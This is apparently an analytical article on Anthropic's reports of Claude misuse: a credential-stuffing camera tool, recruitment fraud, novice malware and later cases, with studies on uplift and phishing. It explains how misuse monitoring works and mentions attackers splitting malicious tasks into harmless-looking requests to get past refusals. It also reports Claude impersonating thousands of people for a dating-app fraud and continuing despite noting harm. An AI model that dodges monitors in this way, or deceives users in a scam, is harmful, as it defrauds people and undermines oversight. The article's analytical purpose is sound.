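# Camera Credentials, Recruitment Fraud and Novice Malware: Three Cases in Anthropic's March 2025 Report on Misuse of Claude

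## What was the March 2025 report, and what kind of evidence does it offer?

On April 23, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, a web page about people who had used its products for crime and propaganda. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code in response to requests. The page describes four cases. One is an influence operation that used Claude to direct more than a hundred fake social media accounts for paying clients, and it also has a longer, separate report. The other three are described in about two hundred words each.

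In the camera case, a skilled developer used Claude to improve software that gathered leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras, aiming to access the cameras. In the recruitment case, fraudsters posing as hiring managers used Claude to polish their messages to job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe. In the malware case, a person with little coding skill used Claude to build malicious software beyond their own ability. Anthropic calls such people threat actors, the security industry's term for a person or group that attempts a malicious act.

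Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases. It also wrote that it had not confirmed real-world deployment in any of them, meaning use of the tool or scam against actual victims. This leaves open whether anyone was harmed without Anthropic being able to see it.

The month in the title does not match the date of publication, and Anthropic does not date the activity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates Anthropic's detection of all four operations to March, but its only sources are Anthropic's page and articles about it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, discussed the period more loosely in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, a trade-press article from November 2025. He recalled that in March attackers were copying and pasting from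 chatbot conversations as they tried to build malware or phishing lures (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Klein did not name the three cases, but his description fits them. They belong to an early stage of AI misuse, before attackers commonly let a model carry out the attack itself.

### How Anthropic found the cases

Anthropic credits three automated methods, backed by human investigators. The simplest is the classifier, a program that checks a user's request, or Claude's answer to it, for signs of harm. Classifiers take little computing power, but they check only one exchange at a time. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from someone defrauding advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

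Clio, the second method, looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that a model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model then titles and describes each cluster. Analysts can browse the clusters without reading the conversations. In ordinary research, Clio protects privacy by discarding any cluster that comes from only a few accounts. Safety investigators switch that protection off and can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

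The third method starts from a single user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains the steps. A model briefly summarizes each exchange. It then reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes an overview that rates the potential for harm and cites the exchanges that support the rating. A human reviewer reads the overview and, if it looks worrying, reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present. That check covered sessions in which Claude operated a computer, so it does not directly show how well the method handles long conversations about malware or fraud.

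Anthropic does not say which method caught which case. Hierarchical summarization seems more likely to have caught the three smaller ones, because each involved one actor or a small group, and Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

The human step matters a great deal. When Tamkin and colleagues looked for false alarms, they found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless conversations in which users wanted advice on résumés and job applications or asked programming questions that touched on security or networking. Individual requests in the recruitment and camera cases would look much like these. Such work is dual use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and a single request does not reveal which. Anthropic acknowledges this about the camera case and bases its judgement on the full context of the activity,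 which outsiders have not seen. The tools cannot settle the question alone, since Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intends and does not record what happens after the conversation ends.

### Uplift and the counterfactual

Evidence that a criminal used Claude does not by itself show that Claude helped. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than they would have without it. The counterfactual is what the actor would have achieved without AI, using search engines, ready-made tools or other people.

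Suppose, for example, that a fraudster sends 1,000 messages written with an AI model's help and gets 30 replies. The same fraudster would have had 10 replies writing entirely alone, or 24 with a free grammar checker and a borrowed template. Few people work entirely alone, so the counterfactual is 24 replies and the uplift is 6, a gain of a quarter. A comparison with the unaided fraudster would put the uplift at 20, more than three times the actual figure. Someone who knew only that 30 people had replied could not estimate the uplift at all.

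For the three cases in the March 2025 report, even the equivalent of the 30 is missing, because Anthropic confirmed no victims. It observed preparation, in the form of code that a person wrote or improved with Claude and text that Claude edited. Preparation can also show uplift, in hours saved or in tools that would otherwise not exist, but only if we know something about how the same person would have done without Claude.

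The word "uplift" does not appear on the web page. The closest claim is in the second of two "key learnings", where Anthropic writes that generative AI can "accelerate capability development for less sophisticated actors" and may bring them to a level that only more proficient people could previously reach. Anthropic hedges this claim with "can" and "potentially". The claim also compares a beginner who has AI with an expert who does not, whereas uplift requires a comparison with the same beginner using whatever else was available in early 2025. It does not cover the camera actor, whom Anthropic describes as sophisticated.

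A much longer Anthropic report from September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does use the term "uplift". It defines uplift as the boost in capability that AI provides, or how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. It assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an operation runs, how many targets it covers and how far it gets with each. The three earlier cases would not count under the harm part of that definition, since nobody has shown that any harm occurred. The later report also gives explicit estimates of uplift, which the March 2025 report does not. In a case involving a bird flu researcher, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mainly clerical, partly because the researcher had access only to its weaker models.

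### What a reader cannot check

The report includes none of the prompts or Claude's answers from the three cases. It does not name the version of Claude involved, although versions differ considerably in skill. It also does not say how long any of the activity lasted. This matters most in the malware case, because a beginner improving over a week is different evidence from one improving over a year. The number of accounts is also unclear. The report mentions one banned account in the camera case and gives no figure for the other two, and it refers to both the camera and recruitment cases sometimes as the work of a single actor and sometimes as the work of several people.

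The 2025 page also has no information about Claude's refusals in any of the three cases. Claude declines many harmful requests, so the help a criminal received depends on which ones it fulfilled. The 2026 report sometimes gives these details. In it, Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards did less well once the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

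Finally, the page contains no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a web domain or a file's digital fingerprint, that let outsiders detect an attack or check that it took place.

Readers also have to take Anthropic's word on how it chose the cases. It calls them "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring, but says it selected them because they clearly illustrate emerging trends. Cases chosen for clarity may well be representative in the weak sense that they belong to a recurring pattern, but this doesn't show how common the pattern is, or whether typical cases are duller and less successful than these.

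Anthropic's ban totals do not show how many people resembled the camera actor or the novice. The company banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and four case studies are a very small selection by comparison. But a ban is not good evidence of crime. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, and lists breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and of its rules on supported regions among the possible grounds.

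Anthropic picks cases from those it has detected, and a person who states a criminal purpose outright is easier to catch than one who disguises it. Anthropic made this point in 2026 about biological research, where it took overt malice as a sign that an actor was not very sophisticated. If the same holds for cybercrime, careless beginners will be overrepresented among detected cases, which would partly explain the prominence of beginners in such reports.

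In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described its selection differently, writing that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. That description is more defensible than "representative" and probably fits the 2025 cases better.

### The dispute over verification

In November 2025, a different Anthropic report set off a public argument about whether outsiders can trust reports of this kind. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Critics directed their sharpest criticism at this report and were not discussing the camera, recruitment or malware cases, though some of their objections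 apply to those cases as well.

Critics mainly complained that the report lacked evidence. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack, objected that a threat report should give defenders domain names, file fingerprints and other markers to search for on their own networks, and that this one gave none and contained little that anyone could verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same objection and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His accusation is about motive, so it could be true even if every detail in the report were accurate.

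According to CyberScoop, Klein answered that Anthropic shares indicators privately with technology firms and research labs that have agreements with it. This meets the practical need of some defenders, but it doesn't help readers check whether the published account is right.

The research and advisory firm Forrester offered a broader defence in its commentary *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, arguing that security professionals who dismiss these disclosures lose evidence they could not get elsewhere, because only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use them. This argument is strong for the three cases of March 2025, which had no known victims and so nobody else to report them. But Anthropic's account is hard to contradict when no one else has the evidence, and the company has a commercial interest in the story. Forrester itself grants that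 the reports are marketing, designed to show customers that the vendor catches and stops abuse.

Privacy is an obstacle to the obvious remedy of letting independent researchers read the conversations. In a pilot run by Anthropic, outside partners studied data on the use of Claude and were free to publish findings inconvenient to the company, but even they never had access to the raw conversations.

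Readers can check some of the September 2026 report, which they could not do with the 2025 page. The later report publishes indicators for many of its cases. For a network of deceptive dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address and app package names that outsiders can look up. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside group, which then independently confirmed who was involved.

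Indicators address djnn's objection better than they address one from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Easterly credited Anthropic with disclosing the espionage campaign but observed that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had actually accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. This is again the question of what attackers could have done without AI, and a list of domains does not answer it. A file fingerprint might have helped a little in the malware case. If a copy of the novice's program had surfaced, analysts could have used the fingerprint to identify it, then compared the program with ready-made kits already in circulation.

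## What did Claude add for the camera-credential actor and the recruitment fraudsters?

### Leaked passwords and security cameras

The owner of an internet-connected security camera can usually watch it remotely through a login page, and so can anyone else who finds the page and has the right username and password. Criminals get passwords in bulk from stealer logs, which are files of passwords and browsing data that malicious software has copied from an infected computer. They trade these files, for example in groups on the messaging app Telegram, and try the leaked logins on other services and devices to see which still work, a practice called credential stuffing.

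Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords and rarely change them. If someone uses the same password for an online shop and their front-door camera, malware that copies the shop password from their laptop exposes the camera too. A password that leaked two years ago still works if the owner never changed it. With a long list of passwords, a long list of camera addresses and a way to try one against the other, an attacker can break into cameras without finding a flaw in their software.

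Anthropic describes the camera actor as a skilled developer whose systems drew on commercial services that sell breach data and on private communities that trade stealer logs. Claude could not have supplied that access, but it helped with the actor's software. It rewrote the actor's open-source scraping toolkit, which collects data from websites, to make it easier to maintain. It wrote scripts to gather the web addresses of possible targets and helped build a system to process posts from Telegram groups that share stealer logs. It also improved the search interface and the code behind it.

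Most of this is ordinary, dual-use programming. Price-comparison sites scrape web pages, and corporate security teams search stealer logs for their own employees' passwords and reset them. The camera actor differed from a security team only in whose passwords they were collecting and why, so Anthropic had to look beyond the individual requests to tell the two apart.

Anthropic writes that the actor was trying to build a way to force access to cameras, but none of the tasks it lists for Claude involve the break-in itself, such as testing passwords against the cameras. Either Claude did not help with that step or Anthropic left it out.

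Claude probably only saved the actor labour, since the actor already had the skill and the data. The time saved could still matter because owners change leaked passwords, so a tool that is ready a month sooner might open some cameras that a later one would not. But Anthropic does not estimate how much time Claude saved, and it has not confirmed that the actor got into any cameras.

### Later cases of credential theft

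Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an actor on a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to profile victims from stolen data in stealer logs. The camera actor had used Claude to improve software that processed leaks, but this actor gave Claude access to the logs themselves through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to outside files and programs. The system sorted the websites each victim visited into categories, such as social media or games, and ranked them by number of visits to show the person's habits. A criminal with thousands of logs could use these profiles to decide whom to attack first.

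The evidence for this case is thin. The actor was showing off the system on the forum, and Anthropic does not identify any attack that resulted. One sentence in the account, about refining "evasion techniques", doesn't seem to belong here, since it appears word for word in an unrelated malware case in the same report.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported confirmed break-ins that it linked to a French-speaking criminal, whom it suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters. This person used a system running on ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search the code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The system checked what it found and sent the working credentials to a Telegram group as they came in. A second system collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Together,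 the two systems supplied the logins for most of the confirmed break-ins.

The size of this operation does not show how much Claude added to the actor's abilities, because programs could download files and search them for keys long before language models existed, and Anthropic does not say which parts of the system Claude wrote or ran. Anthropic is clearer about another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own, did nearly all of the work in that operation, which in about 34 hours took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations.

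The September 2026 report also describes a successful attack on cameras by a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group found flaws in the access controls of camera-streaming services and collected tokens that let it watch victims' live streams. It used AI at every stage of its wider operation, but Anthropic does not specify Claude's part in the camera intrusions. A strong, unique password would probably not have protected these victims, though it would have defeated the credential stuffing the March 2025 actor had in mind.

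### Fake hiring managers with better English

The fake hiring managers claimed to work for real companies and wanted personal information from the job seekers they contacted. Claude polished their messages and helped them develop convincing stories about the recruitment and write interview questions and scenarios. Anthropic draws particular attention to what it calls "language sanitization", in which the fraudsters pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would.

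When Claude corrects a scam message, it removes a warning sign, because many people treat bad grammar as a mark of fraud. The reader then has to rely on other clues, such as the sender's address or a request for passport details before any interview. Claude can also correct every message in an exchange. Without that help, a fraudster might copy a flawless job advertisement from a real company and then give themselves away in the first reply they wrote.

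Anthropic has not confirmed that anyone fell for this scam, so Claude's contribution has to be judged indirectly, from whether the fraudsters could have got the same help elsewhere and whether better English deceives more people.

The camera-credential actor and the recruitment fraudsters could have got much of Claude's help elsewhere. Translation and grammar tools were common long before 2025, and rival chatbots were common by then. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers interviewed insiders from criminal groups that run romance scams, largely with coerced workers. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. The groups routinely used AI to polish tone and fluency, translate messages and draft replies. A grammar checker would have corrected the recruitment fraudsters' mistakes but would not have invented an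 interview, so Claude probably added something over older tools, though it may have added nothing over ChatGPT.

### Does better English deceive more people?

Language errors are a less reliable warning than people assume. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) compared 164 job advertisements that had led to forced labour with 300 legitimate ones. Spelling error rates did not differ significantly, but grammar errors were more common in the deceptive advertisements by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference with a lot of overlap. Some of that gap may come from the software that read the text off the images, since the deceptive images were blurrier. The content was a better clue. Visas or sponsorship appeared in 49% of the deceptive advertisements and 4% of the legitimate ones, and correcting the grammar would not change that. However, these were public advertisements, and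 a private exchange with a fake manager may contain different warning signs.

Many scammers do not polish their messages. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, found poor grammar and typing errors in many of the opening messages, as well as a group of 600 identical messages.

Good English probably helps a fraudster less in messages to job seekers in Eastern Europe than in a message to someone in London. Most job seekers in the region are not native speakers of English, and some will not notice a missing "the", which has no equivalent in Polish or Ukrainian. A genuine hiring manager there might also leave it out.

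But non-native speakers aren't necessarily easier to fool. For *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues surveyed 400 fluent English speakers in the United States and found that native speakers of Mandarin, Korean and Spanish were at lower risk from phishing emails than native English speakers. People with weaker English may respond differently. In a small test with 19 African refugees in the United States, *Linguistic Hooks* found that limited English and low digital literacy often led recent arrivals to ignore phishing emails or fail to recognise them. Writing better English doesn't help a scammer reach people who ignore emails in English.

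The cleanest test of language sanitization would send a clumsy scam message to half of a group and a polished version to the other half. The nearest large experiment instead compares AI writing with competent human writing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 staff of a German university and counted who clicked on the link. A generic email written by people got clicks from 4.1% of recipients, and one written by AI got clicks from 3.7%. One email asked for a password reset and the other invited staff to take a survey, so the comparison does not isolate the wording, but it gives no sign that AI prose by itself gets more people to click.

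Personal details made a much larger difference. When AI models used web pages about each recipient to write a tailored email, 10.0% clicked. When a researcher did the same by hand, spending up to seven minutes on each person, 24.2% clicked, although only 99 people received those emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that AI could match human experts at phishing. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails that experts had tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written alone, and 56% for AI emails produced with some human help. The AI may have done better here partly because the researchers used stronger models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and started from each volunteer's stated workplace and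 field. The ordinary emails lacked personal details as well as expert writing, so the gap between 12% and 54% does not measure the effect of good English alone.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) provides the strongest support for Anthropic's claim. In the study, 70 people rated how suspicious emails looked on a scale from one to five. Real phishing emails averaged 4.44, while AI-written ones averaged 2.75, slightly less than harmless emails. The researchers mainly credit the personal details that the AI took from social media, but their figures also show a large gap in language. A panel of AI models judged only 51% of the real phishing emails to be naturally written, against nearly all of the AI-written ones, so the writing in many real scams could be improved. However, the participants were not the people the emails targeted, and someone who finds an email plausible may still not act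 on it.

On this evidence, Claude's polishing probably helped the recruitment fraudsters a little, mainly with applicants whose English was good enough to notice mistakes. The invented interviews may have helped more, because they gave applicants a reason to keep talking and hand over personal details, but none of these studies tests that.

### From editing messages to holding conversations

Claude contributed nothing in one closely related case. The North Korean campaign known as Contagious Interview sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. According to Anthropic, its operators created four accounts on October 22, 2024. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the operators abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The campaign continued, and outside researchers have put the number of victims at more than 140. The fake recruiters evidently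 did not need Claude, though they may have used other models.

North Korea's remote-worker scheme reverses the roles, with fake applicants deceiving real employers. The workers used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and do the jobs they got. About 80% of their use was consistent with active employment. Anthropic concludes that they could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude. That may go too far, since chat records don't show what the workers could have managed alone. But Claude clearly did more here than in the recruitment case, because a fake employee has to deliver acceptable work every day, while a fake manager needs only a handful of convincing messages. Some of these workers kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies, according to public reporting that Anthropic cites.

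The move from editing to automation is clearest in romance fraud. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered scammers AI-written replies to their victims. The scammers still ran the conversations themselves. Anthropic later reported that by April 2026, a Chinese app studio had handed most of the conversations to Claude. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, exchanging about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages beyond their quota.

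The studio still needed people for some tasks. About one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who could join a video call or follow a user on social media to make the app seem genuine. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a conversation showed how the studio made its money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

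Automating the conversation may make deception more effective as well as cheaper. In a trial for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%, but the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better.

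Claude replaced far more labour for the dating-app studio than Anthropic described in the camera or recruitment cases. If one worker could handle 1,000 messages a day, 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 170 people. Whether AI makes such a fraud cheaper depends on what those people cost. The insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and that their groups left the final step of extracting large sums to their most skilled staff.

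## What did the novice malware case show about beginners?

Anthropic makes a bolder claim about Claude's effect in the malware case than in the camera or recruitment cases. The person had "limited formal coding skills" and was building tools for doxing (exposing someone's private information) and for remote access to other people's computers.

Anthropic describes how two of the actor's tools changed. One was an open-source toolkit with basic functions, which the actor had probably obtained ready-made. It grew into a suite that included facial recognition and could scan the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software. The other began as a program that generated simple scripts and became a malware builder with a graphical interface, so a user could produce malicious files by choosing options on a screen. The actor wanted these files to get past security software and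 keep access to a computer after infecting it.

Anthropic concludes that AI can "potentially flatten the learning curve" for malicious actors. It reasons that the actor started with little skill and ended up with sophisticated tools because of Claude's help. It also predicts that people like this may move more quickly from low-level activity to serious crime. The case can't support that prediction, because Anthropic has not confirmed that the actor used the malware on anyone.

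### Starting skill and finished tools

Anthropic does not explain how it judged the actor's skill. Its investigators presumably inferred it from the conversations, which is reasonable if the actor kept asking very basic questions. But experienced programmers also ask AI for code they could write themselves, and "limited formal coding skills" could describe a self-taught programmer.

The early versions of the tools are also weak evidence of the actor's own skill. If the actor downloaded the toolkit, its basic functions reflect the ability of whoever wrote it, and the later improvements show how far someone with Claude could extend another person's code. That is impressive for a beginner, but less so than building the whole suite.

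It is also hard to tell how good the finished tools were. A graphical interface makes malware easier to use without making it more dangerous, and programmers can add facial recognition by connecting to existing software. The most serious feature is the builder's "undetectable" output, but Anthropic reports no test of it.

Criminals use the word "undetectable" loosely. *'Junk gun' ransomware*, the security company Sophos's study of cheap malware on criminal forums, explains that sellers call a product "fully undetectable" when online scanners don't flag it. These results almost always come from static checks, which inspect a file without running it. Security software on a victim's computer may also watch what the program does once it starts, so a file can pass the first check and still get caught. Even malware that fails both checks can do harm, because some small businesses have no working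 security software. One forum user claimed to be targeting several such companies.

Claude's share of the work is also uncertain. Anthropic can see what the actor asked Claude, but not what they got from tutorials, other people or rival models. *LLMs & Ransomware*, a December 2025 assessment by the security company SentinelOne, notes that attackers often spread their requests across several models and put the code together offline. If this actor did so, Claude's logs would cover only part of how the malware was made.

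### What the actor could have bought or copied

Without Claude, a novice in early 2025 could still have turned to a large market in ready-made malware. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Sophos found 19 crude varieties of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays, on four criminal forums. Most were for sale, at a median price of $375, and two were free and open source. One product, Evil Extractor, cost between $99 and $199 a month and combined ransomware with password theft, remote access and a way to stay on an infected machine. Criminals had already used it in real attacks. Sophos also says that people have sold cheap, low-quality remote-access malware for decades.

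The March 2025 actor could therefore probably have bought something that did much the same job as the malware builder. Buying is risky, because sellers cheat their customers and sometimes hide malware in the product. Someone who builds a tool with Claude avoids the seller and can keep changing it. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than getting malware in the first place.

Evidence from criminal forums suggests that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, while people who could already program saved time. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analysed 97,895 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. One user explained that without some knowledge of code, "you won't know what part of the code broke". They found no credible account of AI making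 remote-access malware harder to detect. When someone posted a method for getting malware past Windows' built-in antivirus with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another user joked that a threat analyst would celebrate if this was the next generation of malware.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026. By then, forum users were widely using Claude for ordinary programming, but newcomers' complaints indicated that getting anything useful from it still took substantial expertise.

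Forum posts are biased evidence, since anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet and more capable criminals may talk in private groups. The researchers reply that real success would normally have produced a trade in tools and guides, and they found little sign of one. The March 2025 actor may still have been an unusually successful beginner, but the forum evidence makes it harder to treat this person as typical. Hughes and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

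SentinelOne is closer to Anthropic's view. It judges that AI lets people with low to moderate skill assemble working criminal tools by breaking a malicious task into requests that look harmless. But it acknowledges that a few cases are easy to overinterpret and that most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own reports. Its agreement with Anthropic is therefore only partly independent.

### Learning a skill or handing over the work

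The novice's tools could have improved while the novice learned almost nothing, although Anthropic's reference to a learning curve suggests that the person became more capable. If Claude wrote the whole malware builder and the actor only described what they wanted, then after three months the actor would have a better program but might be no more able to write one alone than on the first day.

A ban therefore does less to stop someone who has learned to program, since they keep the skill after losing their account. Someone who relied on a model to write their malware needs another model as soon as an antivirus update detects the malware and they have to change it.

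Experiments with legitimate programmers suggest that handing work over to AI is common and that people learn less when they do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study with ties to Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a code library they had never seen. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower, with the widest gap on finding and fixing errors. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average.

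Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write all the code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39%. Two others also had it write code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have scored well anyway.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a sharper split between output and learning. Participants with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, against 69% for those without it. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Someone who saw only the finished code would have wrongly concluded that the AI group had learned more. Anthropic faces a similar difficulty when it infers the novice's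 progress from their tools.

AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The benefit was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant.

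It would therefore help to know whether the March 2025 actor asked Claude to explain code or only to produce it. Anthropic writes that the actor "used AI to rapidly expand their capabilities", which could describe either use.

### A ransomware seller who seemed to depend on Claude

Anthropic's August 2025 report has stronger evidence that a person of limited skill relied on AI. It describes a UK-based ransomware seller, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-5004. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a kit with a control panel for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool meant to hide Windows programs from security software.

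Anthropic makes a stronger claim here than in the March case: without AI, the seller apparently could not write the core parts of the ransomware or fix them when they failed. The inability to fix them is the stronger evidence of dependence on AI, because a skilled programmer might ask Claude to write code out of laziness but would usually have some idea of what had gone wrong when it broke. Even so, as with the North Korean remote workers, chat records don't show what the seller could have done alone.

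Unlike in the March case, the product in this case was also offered for sale. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and Anthropic published the address of the seller's website, which outsiders could check. Anthropic's summary of the report states that the packages were sold to other criminals, but neither document gives a number of sales or identifies a victim. The advertising shows that the seller expected to find buyers, but it is weaker evidence that the product worked.

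The prices suggest that Claude brought a new seller into an existing trade. The basic product cost $400, about the median price in Sophos's earlier survey, so buyers already had similar options. But this ransomware included features to frustrate security analysts, which only two of the 19 adverts in that survey mentioned. If those features worked, a seller who apparently couldn't program them had used Claude to offer a more advanced product than many rivals did.

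Anthropic wrote of a learning curve for the March novice, but it describes the seller's technical competence as "outsourced rather than acquired". That description fits the evidence better, and it may fit the March case too.

### An expert who still relied on Claude

The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about how Windows works internally but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The developer disguised malware as ordinary applications, such as Zoom, and appears to have targeted people through fake downloads.

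This case left evidence outside Anthropic's systems. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site where anyone can upload a file to see which antivirus products flag it. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. They show that the code had left the conversation and become a file. Anthropic never established this for the novice's malware.

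Anthropic treats the uploads as a sign that the developer may have been using the malware on victims, but the developer could also have uploaded the files. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) found that malware authors submit their own work to public analysis services to test it, and SentinelOne describes them doing the same on VirusTotal. Two hours is very little time for a victim to download a fake application, become suspicious and upload it. Uploads from three countries are harder to attribute to one person, although the developer could have hidden their location or shared the file with others. Anthropic did not publish the files' fingerprints, so outsiders cannot easily look them up to investigate who uploaded them.

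The developer's expertise also complicates the claim about beginners. If AI helps beginners more than experts, it narrows the gap between them, which is called skill levelling. But this developer understood advanced techniques and still relied on Claude for most of the implementation. An expert can also tell when Claude's code is wrong, which a beginner often cannot. Claude could therefore make both of them more productive while widening the gap between them.

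## Do later trials and account data confirm that AI lifts low-skill attackers?

A randomised trial can show what novices would have managed without AI, which chat records can't, because it gives AI to some participants and withholds it from others who are otherwise similar. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned such a trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which give only limited support to the idea that AI makes beginners more capable attackers.

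### The RAND trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with varying technical skill tried to solve hacking exercises. RAND gave half of them access to leading AI models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The exercises formed three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack.

AI did not clearly help people finish the chains. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The larger gain among novices fits skill levelling, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

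An 18-point uplift means that 18 more novices out of every 100 finish the chain with AI than without it. The relative increase depends on the baseline. If 20 would finish without AI (an invented figure), 38 would finish with it, nearly twice as many. If 60 would finish without AI, 78 would finish with it, an increase of less than a third.

A gain of this size can still be due to chance if the groups are small. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, again an invented figure. At the 20% baseline, the gain would be about seven people. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. Such a trial could not rule out either no benefit or a very large one.

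Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI than without, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Someone who would have given up on hacking early might therefore keep going, even if AI helps them less with the later steps.

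Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. A criminal can avoid some refusals by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute found that such models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

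The trial is less informative about the March 2025 novice, who was building malware rather than breaking into practice systems. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, but someone at home can work on a project for weeks. If a beginner could write a malware builder in 40 hours with Claude but could not write one without it, the uplift would be large, yet both groups would fail in an eight-hour trial.

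### An agent on the same challenges

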